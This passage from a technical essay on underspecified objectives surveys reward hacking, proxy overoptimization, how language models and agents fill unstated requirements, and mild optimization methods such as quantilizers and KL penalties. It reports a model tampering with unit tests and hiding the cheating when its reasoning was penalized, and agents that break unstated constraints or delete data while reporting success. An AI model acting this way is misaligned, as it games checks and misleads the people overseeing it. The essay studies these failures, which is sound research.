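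The experiments fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. Xu calls the change to the reward model slight but does not measure it. Each condition had only one model, so some of the differences may be ordinary variation between training runs, which Xu describes as common. Leaving out prompts changes the training data as well as the balance of rewards. The runs also included a small KL penalty, so they did not purely maximize reward.

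Most of Xu's other evidence reinterprets results from other groups. OpenAI's o3-mini learned to tamper with unit tests when the grader checked only whether the tests passed. When researchers also penalized reasoning that revealed the cheating, the model often kept cheating but hid it. In another study, training Qwen2.5-7B to reason raised its accuracy on mathematics from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of answers that met all of the user's constraints fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. These cases show what can happen when a reward leaves something out, but not that a small change in reward caused a jump in behaviour. Xu concedes that the size of the change in the o3-mini case is unknown.

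Better-controlled evidence comes from training in which a program checks the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in such checkers. In one arithmetic experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) varied how often this error occurred. When the checker made the error every time, training collapsed. When it made the error 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the model no longer exploited the error.

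A rough calculation suggests that the collapse is a switch between two strategies. A model that answers honestly and is right 85.6% of the time earns an average reward of 0.856. One that just writes "python" earns an average equal to the checker's error rate, which is 1, 0.8 or 0.5 depending on the setting. The two strategies therefore tie at an error rate of 85.6%, between the setting that caused collapse and the 80% setting that didn't. Early in training, honest answers earn less, so writing "python" can earn more even at 80%. This would explain why one run at that setting began to collapse and recovered after about a hundred steps. The calculation is approximate because a model can also try to answer correctly and add the trigger word.

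Whether the "python" error counts as small depends on the measure. In Xu's theorems, the size of a change is the largest difference in reward anywhere, so the error is as large as possible, because a wrong answer gets 1 instead of 0. The error looks small only when averaged over what the model writes at the start of training, when the trigger word is rare. A small average gives little protection, because optimization moves the model towards the wrongly rewarded outputs.

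### Large changes that leave behaviour alone

A large change in reward can also have no effect on the best policy. In the review-folder example, potential shaping moved the reward for archiving from 4 to −6 without changing any choice. That change of 10 had no effect because it preserved the ranking of the available courses of action, whereas a change of 0.01 reversed the ranking of A and B. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, show that shaping also leaves the average update of a policy-gradient method, a common way of training policies, unchanged, although it can make individual updates noisier.

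Random errors often preserve the ranking. If a checker accepts wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and rejects right ones with probability ρ⁻, the average reward is

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong)

When both error rates are 40%, right answers earn 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.4, so the objective still favours right answers. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. At 50%, right and wrong answers earn the same average reward, and the model learned nothing. But the formula describes only the objective, not the whole training process, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards flipped.

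Completely random rewards are an extreme case because they give every policy the same expected score. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them still raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the improvement for Qwen but found little or no benefit for a Llama model. On the LiveMathBench benchmark, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a marginal improvement on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

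Since the objective could not have favoured any of these policies, the result must have come from the starting model and the training procedure, just as the starting point partly determines the answer in early stopping. Some researchers think a step in the training algorithm amplifies the model's existing behaviours, while others think Qwen had memorized test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could complete the text of more than half of them, compared with 4% for Llama.

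### What a jump costs

A jump between tied actions barely changes the score under the objective itself. If two rewards differ by at most δ, any policy's total scores under them differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). The best policy for one reward therefore scores at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below the best possible score under the other. In the example with A and B, choosing the wrong action lowers the score by 0.01.

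In a long task, however, small errors in the objective can add up even if no actions are nearly tied at first. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy gives a small reward for reaching an intermediate state on the way to the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100, but the system then needs about a thousand steps to reach it again, for an average of 0.1 per step. If the proxy also gives 5 for every step spent in the intermediate state, the best policy under the proxy is to stay there and never reach the goal.

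The other danger is that the objective leaves something out. In the project folder, deleting every file and moving them all into a subfolder are tied, and a bonus of 0.001 for freeing disk space would make deletion score higher. The proxy score would hardly change, but the owner would lose her raw measurements. Entropy regularization would make the policy stable under small changes in the objective, but it doesn't solve this problem. With only these two options, the softened policy would delete everything about half the time.

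Xu describes the general case by splitting the true reward into the part used in training and a missing part. If the trained policy sometimes reaches a state where one action is among the best by the training reward and scores higher on the missing part than the policy does on average, the policy cannot be optimal for the true reward. Adding a little of the missing part to the training reward would break the tie correctly, but only someone who knows what is missing can add it. The result doesn't show how much true reward the policy loses because of the omission.

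### When the objective omits something that matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a simple model to work out how much harm an omission from the objective can cause. A state of the world is a list of L attributes, and the person's utility rises with each of them. Increasing any attribute uses up more of a limited supply of resources. The system's objective is a proxy for this utility that also rises with each attribute it includes, but leaves out at least one. The system optimizes this proxy fully, and nobody corrects it along the way.

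"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where utility is 16, and optimizes a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement. Shifting resources towards these two raises utility at first, to a maximum of 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). The proxy is only 10 at that point and can still rise, so the system keeps shifting resources. Utility falls back to 16 at (7, 7, 1, 1), and to about 14.1, lower than at the start, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

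The true score rises and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. This is overoptimization, and it resembles the semiconvergence of an iterative solver that starts to fit the noise. Stopping when the true score peaked would have kept the benefit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that discuss limiting optimization to reduce the risk from a wrong objective.

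Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

That isn't necessarily a disaster, because the lowest level may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit, which is that for any level of utility u, the states that are both possible and at least as good as u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. The condition holds if and only if, for every u, every such proxy and every omitted attribute, fully optimizing the proxy drives utility down to u or below, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

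A short proof shows that the condition leads to unlimited loss. Among all the states at least as good as u, one has the highest proxy score. Lowering an omitted attribute in that state frees resources that can raise the proxy score further. The state with the highest proxy score overall must therefore be worse than u.

Near the proxy's maximum, states with almost the same proxy score can differ greatly in utility. Suppose the owner's utility is the tidiness of her folder plus the safety of her data, that keeping either at level s takes eˢ units of effort, and that 2 units are available. Both attributes start at 0, and the proxy counts only tidiness. Letting safety fall to −5 raises tidiness to 0.690, and letting it fall to −10 raises tidiness to 0.693. The second step raises the proxy by 0.003 but lowers the owner's utility by about 5.

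The theorem shows that optimization eventually does harm, but not how soon, and many real tasks end long before that point. The loss is unlimited only if an omitted attribute can keep falling, whereas in the recommender example the floor at zero limits the damage. The theorem also assumes that the proxy always rewards a little more of what it counts. The number of loose files doesn't meet this assumption, because once none are left the assistant gains nothing by taking more resources. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to that objective, which still has the problem of ties.

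Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also relax their assumptions. If the system keeps every omitted attribute exactly constant, and the proxy scores the others as the person would, any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. This is safe, but it can leave the system nothing to improve. At (1, 1, 7, 7), for example, with diversity and well-being fixed at 7, revenue and engagement already have the highest sum the remaining resources allow.

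Letting the person revise the proxy at regular intervals also helps, provided the system changes the world slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. If it did waste resources, it could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacted, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately.

Combining the two ideas leads to the best state. In each round, the person chooses a proxy containing the attribute that adds the most utility per unit of resources and the one that adds the least, and the system holds everything else fixed. In the recommender example, the first round could trade diversity for revenue and reach (5, 1, 5, 7), with a utility of 18. The second would trade well-being for engagement and reach (5, 5, 5, 5). But this requires the person to know how much each attribute matters at every stage, and the system to be able to hold constant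 things that aren't in its objective.

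## What language models do when instructions leave things out

Both symptoms of an ill-posed problem, many solutions and instability, also appear in working systems. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same image, language and medical models several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. The models were equally accurate on data like those used in training but behaved quite differently when tested under conditions they might meet in use. Several models fit the training data, and an arbitrary detail determined which one the developers got. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations.

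Instructions to a language model also leave things open. Unless the model asks a question, it has to fill the gaps itself.

### Requirements left unstated

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that a developer cares about but hasn't written down. They tested models on explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task they collected 20 plausible requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather, from published prompts, ideas brainstormed by GPT-4o, and mistakes in models' answers. They kept a requirement only if at least one of three human annotators thought it important.

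Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, in rotation, so that every requirement was stated equally often. A script or a second language model then checked each answer against all 20. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, the language model's checks agreed with human judgement 95.6% of the time.

Accuracy was 22.6% lower on average when the prompt left out a requirement. But in 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was highest, at 70.7%, for formatting requirements and lowest, at 22.9%, for requirements that apply only in some situations, like the weather warning. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers have already trained the more universal requirements into their models.

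These good guesses were fragile. How well a model met an unstated requirement varied with the other requirements in the prompt, more than twice as much as for stated requirements. Yang and colleagues also compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Most updates changed accuracy little or improved it, but accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that is easy to skim.

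The obvious remedy is to state everything. Given a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. Given 19 at once, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but others suffered for no obvious reason, and GPT-4o's accuracy at including analogies and examples fell by 81.3%. In a linear inverse problem, another accurate reading can only narrow down the answer. A longer prompt also narrows down what the developer wants, but it makes the model worse at delivering it. (Both models date from 2024, so these figures may be out of date.)

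Yang and colleagues searched for the requirements most worth stating. Their search raised Llama's average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%, largely by dropping requirements the model met anyway. Because the shorter prompts rely on the model's default behavior, a developer has to keep testing the dropped requirements after every update.

### Ten programs that behave alike

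If an instruction has several reasonable readings, we might expect a model's answers to reflect different readings when we give it the instruction several times. Some coding tools rely on this. They generate several programs, run them, and ask the user a question if the programs behave differently.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested the assumption on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They requested a program, ran it on a set of test inputs, then requested another and compared the outputs. They stopped as soon as two programs differed on any input. If all the programs behaved alike up to a set limit, usually ten programs, they called this semantic collapse, meaning that the model had settled on one reading of the task.

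The experiments mainly used 378 short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark, both in their original form and in versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. As expected, underspecified descriptions increased average inconsistency, the chance that two of the sampled programs differ on a random test input. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose 2.79-fold. But a minority of the tasks accounted for the increase. On 50.3% to 73.0% of the underspecified MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the kind of defect, all ten programs behaved alike.

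Ten matching programs are limited evidence that a model reads a task in only one way. If a share ε of the model's programs would behave differently, ten samples miss all of them with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰, which is 5% when ε is about 26%. So at 95% confidence, ten matching samples rule out only values of ε above about 26%. With 25 samples, the share of collapsed tasks fell to between 23.8% and 61.6%. Ruling out values above 1% takes about 300 samples, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for one run through the 378 exercises with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

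Collapse is benign if the model settles on the reading the person intended, and detrimental if it settles on another. One of the original exercises asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text, but doesn't specify what "maximum" means. In the list [3, 7.5, "apple", 5], the largest number is 7.5, the largest integer is 5, and the last item is "apple" if we sort everything as text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number, but the exercise's author wanted the largest integer, so the collapse was detrimental. The same programs would have been a benign collapse if the author had wanted the largest number, so we can't tell which kind it is from the programs alone. The choice of test inputs also matters, because a program that returns the largest number and one that returns the largest integer both return 5 on a list without decimals, such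 as [3, "apple", 5].

Detrimental collapse affected at least 10% of the original MBPP exercises and between 23% and 55% of the underspecified versions. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, it already affected 18% to 32% of problems with their original descriptions, and making the descriptions vaguer hardly changed the rate. Those problems include worked examples of inputs and outputs, which make up for some of the missing text.

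The word "detrimental" needs some care because Richter and Papadakis count a program as wrong if it fails the original exercise's tests, even when the rewritten description no longer points to the original behaviour. With contradictory descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's first program passed on only 12.9% of exercises, compared with 79.7% for the originals, but a human programmer could hardly have done well either. Even in the mixed-list exercise, the largest number is arguably the more natural reading. The models may therefore often be choosing sensibly, but it is a problem that they give no sign that there was a choice. In a simulation with GPT-4.1-mini, a tool that asks a question only when the programs differ returned a wrong program without asking on 11% to 49.7% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

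### Training as an unstated prior

Bayes' rule can explain collapse. If a description fits all three readings of the mixed-list exercise equally well, it leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Suppose training has made a model write the largest-number program 95% of the time. Ten samples will then all agree about 60% of the time. That agreement comes entirely from training, which acts as an unstated prior.

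The guess μ played the same role in the two-number example in the first section. Solving that problem repeatedly with the same μ always gives the same answer, so the consistency is not evidence that μ was right. A new version of a model comes with a new μ, so the answer can change even when the instruction stays the same. This would explain why updates change how models handle unstated requirements more than stated ones.

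Calling training a prior is an inexact interpretation. Nobody wrote down a distribution over readings, and how often a model produces each program also depends on its mistakes and the sampling settings. For example, with the same training and descriptions, raising GPT-4.1-mini's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced detrimental collapse on the original MBPP exercises from 15.1% to 10.3%.

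Still, under this interpretation, a prior should decide the answer when there is no other evidence and give way when there is plenty. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this prediction. They asked coding agents to add a function to a small web application and studied six choices that the task left open, such as whether to return an identifier as the number 1 or the text "1". The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-6-sol.

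With no similar code to imitate, the agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 runs, and all four had the same default for each of the six. The researchers then gave them an application in which all the existing functions did the opposite. Now the agents went against their default in 359 of 360 runs. (The instructions told them to follow the conventions of the existing code, so we can't credit the whole effect to the agents' own weighing of evidence.)

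When the existing code was mixed, small changes could have a large effect. In one setting, two of the three most closely related files used text identifiers, and the third used numbers. gpt-6-sol used text identifiers in none of 15 runs with one arrangement of the files, and in all 15 with another. Repeating the task under either arrangement alone would have given the same result every time, without revealing that moving an example to another file could reverse it. Whether this counts as a small change in the data again depends on the measure. The number of examples stayed the same, but the arrangements that worked best tended to include the file that lists tasks, so the agents evidently did not give every file equal weight. The effect also varied between models, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no detectable sensitivity to placement in the same test.

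Stating the choice worked much better than hinting at it. Zhu and colleagues tested two of the agents on two of the choices, in a setup where all the existing code conflicted with the option they wanted. A written rule that gave the new option priority succeeded in 59 of 60 runs, while a code example without the rule succeeded in 38. Adding the rule is like adding the missing equation to an underdetermined system. The agents had only one or two rules to follow, so they avoided the overload that Yang and colleagues found.

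More detail can also lead a model to rely on the wrong part of its prior. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) describes programming problems that models solved more often after researchers made the wording vaguer. Some phrases in the original wording had led the models to reproduce a memorized but incorrect solution. The most common were lines about constraints, which led models to read the input in a format used by a different programming site.

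### Asking a different model

Agreement among samples from one model may only reflect that model's prior. Consulting several models helps to the extent that their priors differ, but the four agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment came from two companies and shared all six defaults.

Shared conventions can also produce shared errors. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models all gave the energy released by a reaction as 1900 kilojoules per mole, whereas the answer key gave the same quantity per gram, so no method that relies on disagreement could have flagged the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined repeated runs of a single model on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In 28% of the distinct cases, GPT-4.1 gave a unanimous wrong answer for every person who ran them, even with different prompts. Some of that agreement came from the position of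 the answers on the page, and a few questions were ambiguous or had a wrong key.

### Newer models and longer tasks

The two main studies tested models that are no longer the strongest. Zhu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing newer models for collapse. It found even more uniform behaviour, with all 15 runs picking the same option in 23 of 24 combinations of agent and choice. But the experiment counted both options as correct, so it doesn't show how often newer models settle on a reading the person didn't want.

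Two more studies found losses after model updates. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements. In one task, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's earphones so that the two of them can share a podcast, one earbud each. The agent also has to combine the left and right channels, or each listener will hear only one of them. GPT-5 met all the requirements in 44.9% of the tasks, GPT-5.1 in 20.5% and GPT-5.2 in 33.7%. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, did so in 48.3%. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and another passed, which lowers the scores and may exaggerate the differences between versions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports a milder loss in grading search results. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall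 than version 3.1 but got wrong 5.7% of the items that version 3.1 had got right.

On tasks that require many steps, the effect of leaving something out depends on what is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 such tasks and removed or blurred the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits). They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and kept to all the original constraints, including any it hadn't been told about.

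| What the instructions left out | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing constraint is harder to notice than a missing goal, which usually leaves the work visibly unfinished. Without the constraint, the agents finished as often as before but broke the unstated rule nearly every time. In the project folder example, an assistant would delete the raw measurements and report a successful clean-up. The zero in the last row is partly due to the study's design, since Huang and colleagues put forbidden tools within the agents' reach and some of the rules may have been impossible to guess. Still, the result shows that these agents had no general habit of avoiding such tools.

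Results on long tasks also vary from run to run. Across the six kinds of incomplete instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at least once in three runs on 23.9% of the tasks, but in all three on only 10.3%. Some of this variation would occur even with complete instructions, because longer tasks give a model more chances to make mistakes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an early misreading can carry through all the later steps.

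Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied what agents do when an instruction doesn't identify its target, such as "delete the old one" when several files would qualify. They tested mostly small models, on tasks such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service. When the instruction named the target exactly, the agent changed the right thing and nothing else in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. With the vaguest references this fell to 8.6%, yet the agents still acted in 36% to 81% of runs, depending on the model and harness.

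*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a collapse test for long tasks. The researchers removed information from office, programming and tool-use tasks, ran agents several times on each version, and compared the final results. Agents always failed on 146 of the 233 incomplete versions of the office tasks, had mixed results on 54 and always succeeded on 15. The researchers classed the other 18 as new tasks, because every run produced the same result and the agents had correctly followed the new wording. For instance, if a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 loses its age range, a list of all users is a correct answer. The researchers left these cases out of their benchmark, which is reasonable because the shortened request is still a valid task. But a person who wanted only the younger users and forgot to say so would get the wrong list every time, with no disagreement between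 runs to warn them.

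## Staying close to ordinary behaviour: quantilizers and KL penalties

People who tidy a shared folder rarely delete the only copy of something, even when their instructions don't forbid it. A record of how people usually behave therefore contains information that the instructions leave out. Mild optimization means pursuing an objective without maximizing it, and its best-studied forms keep the system close to a reference policy built from such a record. Like the guess μ in Tikhonov's method, the reference policy supplies an answer where the objective doesn't determine one.

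### From thresholds to quantilizers

Satisficing, a simpler form of mild optimization, accepts any option that scores above a threshold. Suppose the owner of the project folder asks for no more than ten loose files. Sorting everything into subfolders passes, and so does deleting everything. The threshold makes the ambiguity worse because every policy that tied for the best score still passes, and now others do too.

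*New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises another objection to satisficing. A satisficer might build a maximizer to do the work, since maximizing is a very effective way to clear a threshold. Satisficing therefore needs a rule for choosing among the acceptable options.

The announcement presents such a rule, the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at the institute. The quantilizer ranks the available actions by proxy score, selects from the top until their total probability under the reference policy reaches a chosen fraction q, and samples from this group in proportion to those probabilities. With q = 0.1, it takes a random action from the best 10% of what the reference policy might do. With q = 1, it imitates the reference policy, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions that the reference policy sometimes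 takes.

The quantilizer never takes more than the whole of an action's reference probability, and it then divides by q so that the total is 1. Writing Q for the quantilizer and π₀ for the reference policy,

Q(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q

Now let c(a) be a hidden cost of each action, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under π₀

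Suppose that when people clean up a folder, they tidy a few files 70% of the time, for a proxy score of 2, and sort everything thoroughly almost 30% of the time, for a score of 8. One time in a million they delete everything, for a score of 10. A maximizer always deletes everything. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 samples from the top-scoring 1% of this behaviour, which is all thorough sorting except for the one-in-a-million deletion. It deletes everything once in 10,000 times, which is 100 times the reference risk and exactly the bound. Otherwise it sorts thoroughly, so the average score rises from 3.8 to 8.0.

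Nobody had to know that deletion was the harmful action. The quantilizer is also optimal in this sense, when we don't know which actions are harmful. To keep the expected cost within 1/q times the reference cost for every possible cost function, we have to allow for one that puts all the cost on a single action, so no action's probability may exceed 1/q times its reference probability. A quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy score under that limit because it raises the probabilities of the top-scoring actions to the limit, starting with the best, until they sum to 1.

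### What the guarantee assumes

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true reward into the stated proxy and an unstated remainder, and assumes that the remainder averages at least −k under the reference policy. If the remainder is never positive, the proxy can overrate actions but not underrate them, and a quantilizer's average true score is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. The k/q term is the largest average loss the remainder can cause, and it grows as q shrinks.

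If the remainder can be large in both directions, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Suppose 1% of ordinary clean-ups destroy something worth 100 to the owner, and another 1% recover a lost file worth 100. The hidden effects average zero, so k is zero. But a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might select only the clean-ups that destroy something, and lose 100 every time. MIRI also mentions this weakness in cases where ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly.

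Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. One proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize it leaned forward and fell over. The other tasks were driving a car out of a valley and playing video pinball. The quantilizers learned to imitate the top-scoring fraction of several hundred to several thousand human demonstrations.

The quantilizers had better true scores than the maximizing agents on all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those two, pinball, was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. Carey points out that these quantilizers were only approximate, since they learned from a sample of behaviour.

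Random choice can also help when the reward signal is faulty. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that picks at random among situations with a high observed reward. If 100 situations look excellent, but 5 of them only because of a faulty sensor, a maximizer may stay in one of those 5 permanently. An agent that chooses at random among the 100 gets a high true reward 95% of the time.

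### Bad references, weak references and long tasks

The bound is relative to the reference policy, so a quantilizer can still make that policy's mistakes, up to 1/q times as often. If people delete irreplaceable data in 1% of clean-ups, the bound gives no protection at q = 0.01, because it allows deletion in 100 × 1% = 100% of clean-ups.

A reference policy can also be too weak. Suppose the task needs a plan so unusual that people would come up with it once in a million attempts. To choose it reliably, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million, but the same q allows a one-in-a-million disaster to become certain, because a plan's probability under the reference policy doesn't indicate whether the plan is brilliant or terrible.

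Risk also accumulates. Over 10,000 clean-ups, a one-in-a-million risk of disaster each time adds up to about a 1% chance of at least one disaster. If the risk is one in 10,000 each time, the chance is 63%.

We could quantilize the whole series of decisions at once, choosing from the best 1% of complete plans. If the harms from each decision add up, the bound on total harm is the same as for quantilizing each decision separately. But some harms depend on a combination of decisions. Suppose people delete an original file 10% of the time and, independently, its backup 10% of the time, so they lose both 1% of the time. Quantilizing each decision separately with q = 0.1 could raise the chance of losing both to 100%, while quantilizing the pair with the same q keeps it at or below 10%. In general, quantilizing n decisions separately can make a combination up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely.

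Choosing from the best 1% of whole plans is safer than choosing from the best 1% at every decision, but it achieves much less. If a plan consists of 10,000 independent decisions whose scores follow bell curves of equal width, it improves the total score by only a hundredth as much.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* takes an intermediate approach to tasks with many steps. It treats the hidden cost as an unknown penalty that can occur at each step, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. This would cover the backup example only if the system's description of the situation includes the fact that the backup is gone.

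### The KL-penalized optimum

When developers fine-tune a language model with a KL penalty, the rewards usually come from a reward model that has learned from human comparisons. The objective is

average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where the weight β plays the part of α in Tikhonov's method. To find the best policy, define

π\*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β)/Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β·log[π\*(a)/π₀(a)] + β·log Z. If we put this into the objective, the terms containing π₀ cancel and leave

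β·log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for whole sequences of actions. If the reference policy chooses uniformly at random, π\* is the entropy-softened policy from the earlier section.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The original model π₀ is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π\* is the posterior. Halving β has the same effect as receiving the same evidence twice. This parallel with regularization is exact, but the posterior is a distribution over the model's outputs, not over what the owner might have meant. The evidence is the assumption that outputs with a high reward are good. If the reward is wrong, that assumption is false, and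 a correct Bayesian update can favour bad outputs.

The penalty is useful even when the reward is right. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text or texts. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that nobody would want a language model that writes only one thing. They also note that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β, and does not yet explain why the average reward in training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

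The formula gives that relation in the simple case where rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is s, the optimum raises the average reward by s²/β at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s times the square root of twice the divergence. This only partly explains the observations, because they come from training runs that may not have reached the optimum.

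In practice the reference policy is a learned imitation of people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that this can defeat the KL penalty. Suppose a person would delete a whole project once in a billion clean-ups. An imitator trained on 10,000 clean-ups without a deletion may still assign deletion a probability of about one in 10,000. Staying close to the imitator then permits far more deletion than staying close to the person would. Quantilizers have the same problem. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer based on this imitator could delete the project up to 1% of the time.

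The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which assigns low probability to anything the person might never do and asks for help when it is unsure. The paper proves that a KL penalty towards a sufficiently pessimistic imitator is at least as strict as one towards the person. But an extremely pessimistic imitator could assign zero probability to every action, leaving no acceptable policy.

### Comparing density ratios

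Best-of-N sampling needs no further training. The system draws N outputs from the reference policy, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. It can return an output only if that output is among the N samples, and the chance of this is at most N times the output's reference probability. The density ratio therefore never exceeds N, just as it never exceeds 1/q for a quantilizer.

The KL optimum has no such fixed limit. Its density ratio is exp(r/β)/Z, which can be as large as exp(range of the reward/β). For rewards between 0 and 1, that is about 7 with β = 0.5 and about 22,000 with β = 0.1. The folder example shows the consequences when the proxy overrates deletion more severely:

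| Policy | Chance of deleting everything if the proxy scores it 10 | If the proxy scores it 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Best of 100 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | about 1 in 41,000 | 99.99% |
| Maximizer | 100% | 100% |

The quantilizer and best-of-100 use only the ranking of the actions, so the size of the error makes no difference once deletion ranks first. The KL penalty is the safest of the three methods when the error is moderate, but it gives almost no protection when the error is large.

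A quantilizer optimizes slightly harder than best-of-N with the same limit on density ratios. If no two outputs tie, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 lands on average at the 99.5th percentile of the reference policy's scores, and best-of-100 at the 99th. The quantilizer's KL divergence is log(1/q), or 4.6. For best-of-N, researchers have long used the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 3.6. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula is only an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the bound under weaker assumptions. In the folder example, best-of-100 nearly always returns thorough sorting, which has a 30% chance under the reference policy, so the true divergence is about 1.2.

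A limit on density ratios does not make behaviour stable. Suppose that actions A and B from the earlier example, which score 1.01 and 1.00, each have a reference probability of 1%, and that every other action scores less. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 always chooses A. If a small error swaps the two scores, the quantilizer always chooses B, so it fails Hadamard's third condition just as a maximizer does. Best-of-100 is also sensitive to the swap, choosing A 63% of the time before it and 23% after. The KL optimum changes little unless β is very small.

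### Softening best-of-N

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse a method that combines both kinds of protection. Soft best-of-N draws N outputs and then picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always taking the best. This is the entropy bonus again, applied to the choice among the N samples. As β approaches zero the method becomes ordinary best-of-N, and as N grows it approaches the KL optimum. For rewards between 0 and 1, Aminian and colleagues prove that its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most

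log[N/(1 + (N − 1)·exp(−1/β))]

By the same argument, the density ratio is at most the expression in square brackets, which never exceeds either N or exp(1/β). With N = 100 and β = 0.5, this bound is 6.9.

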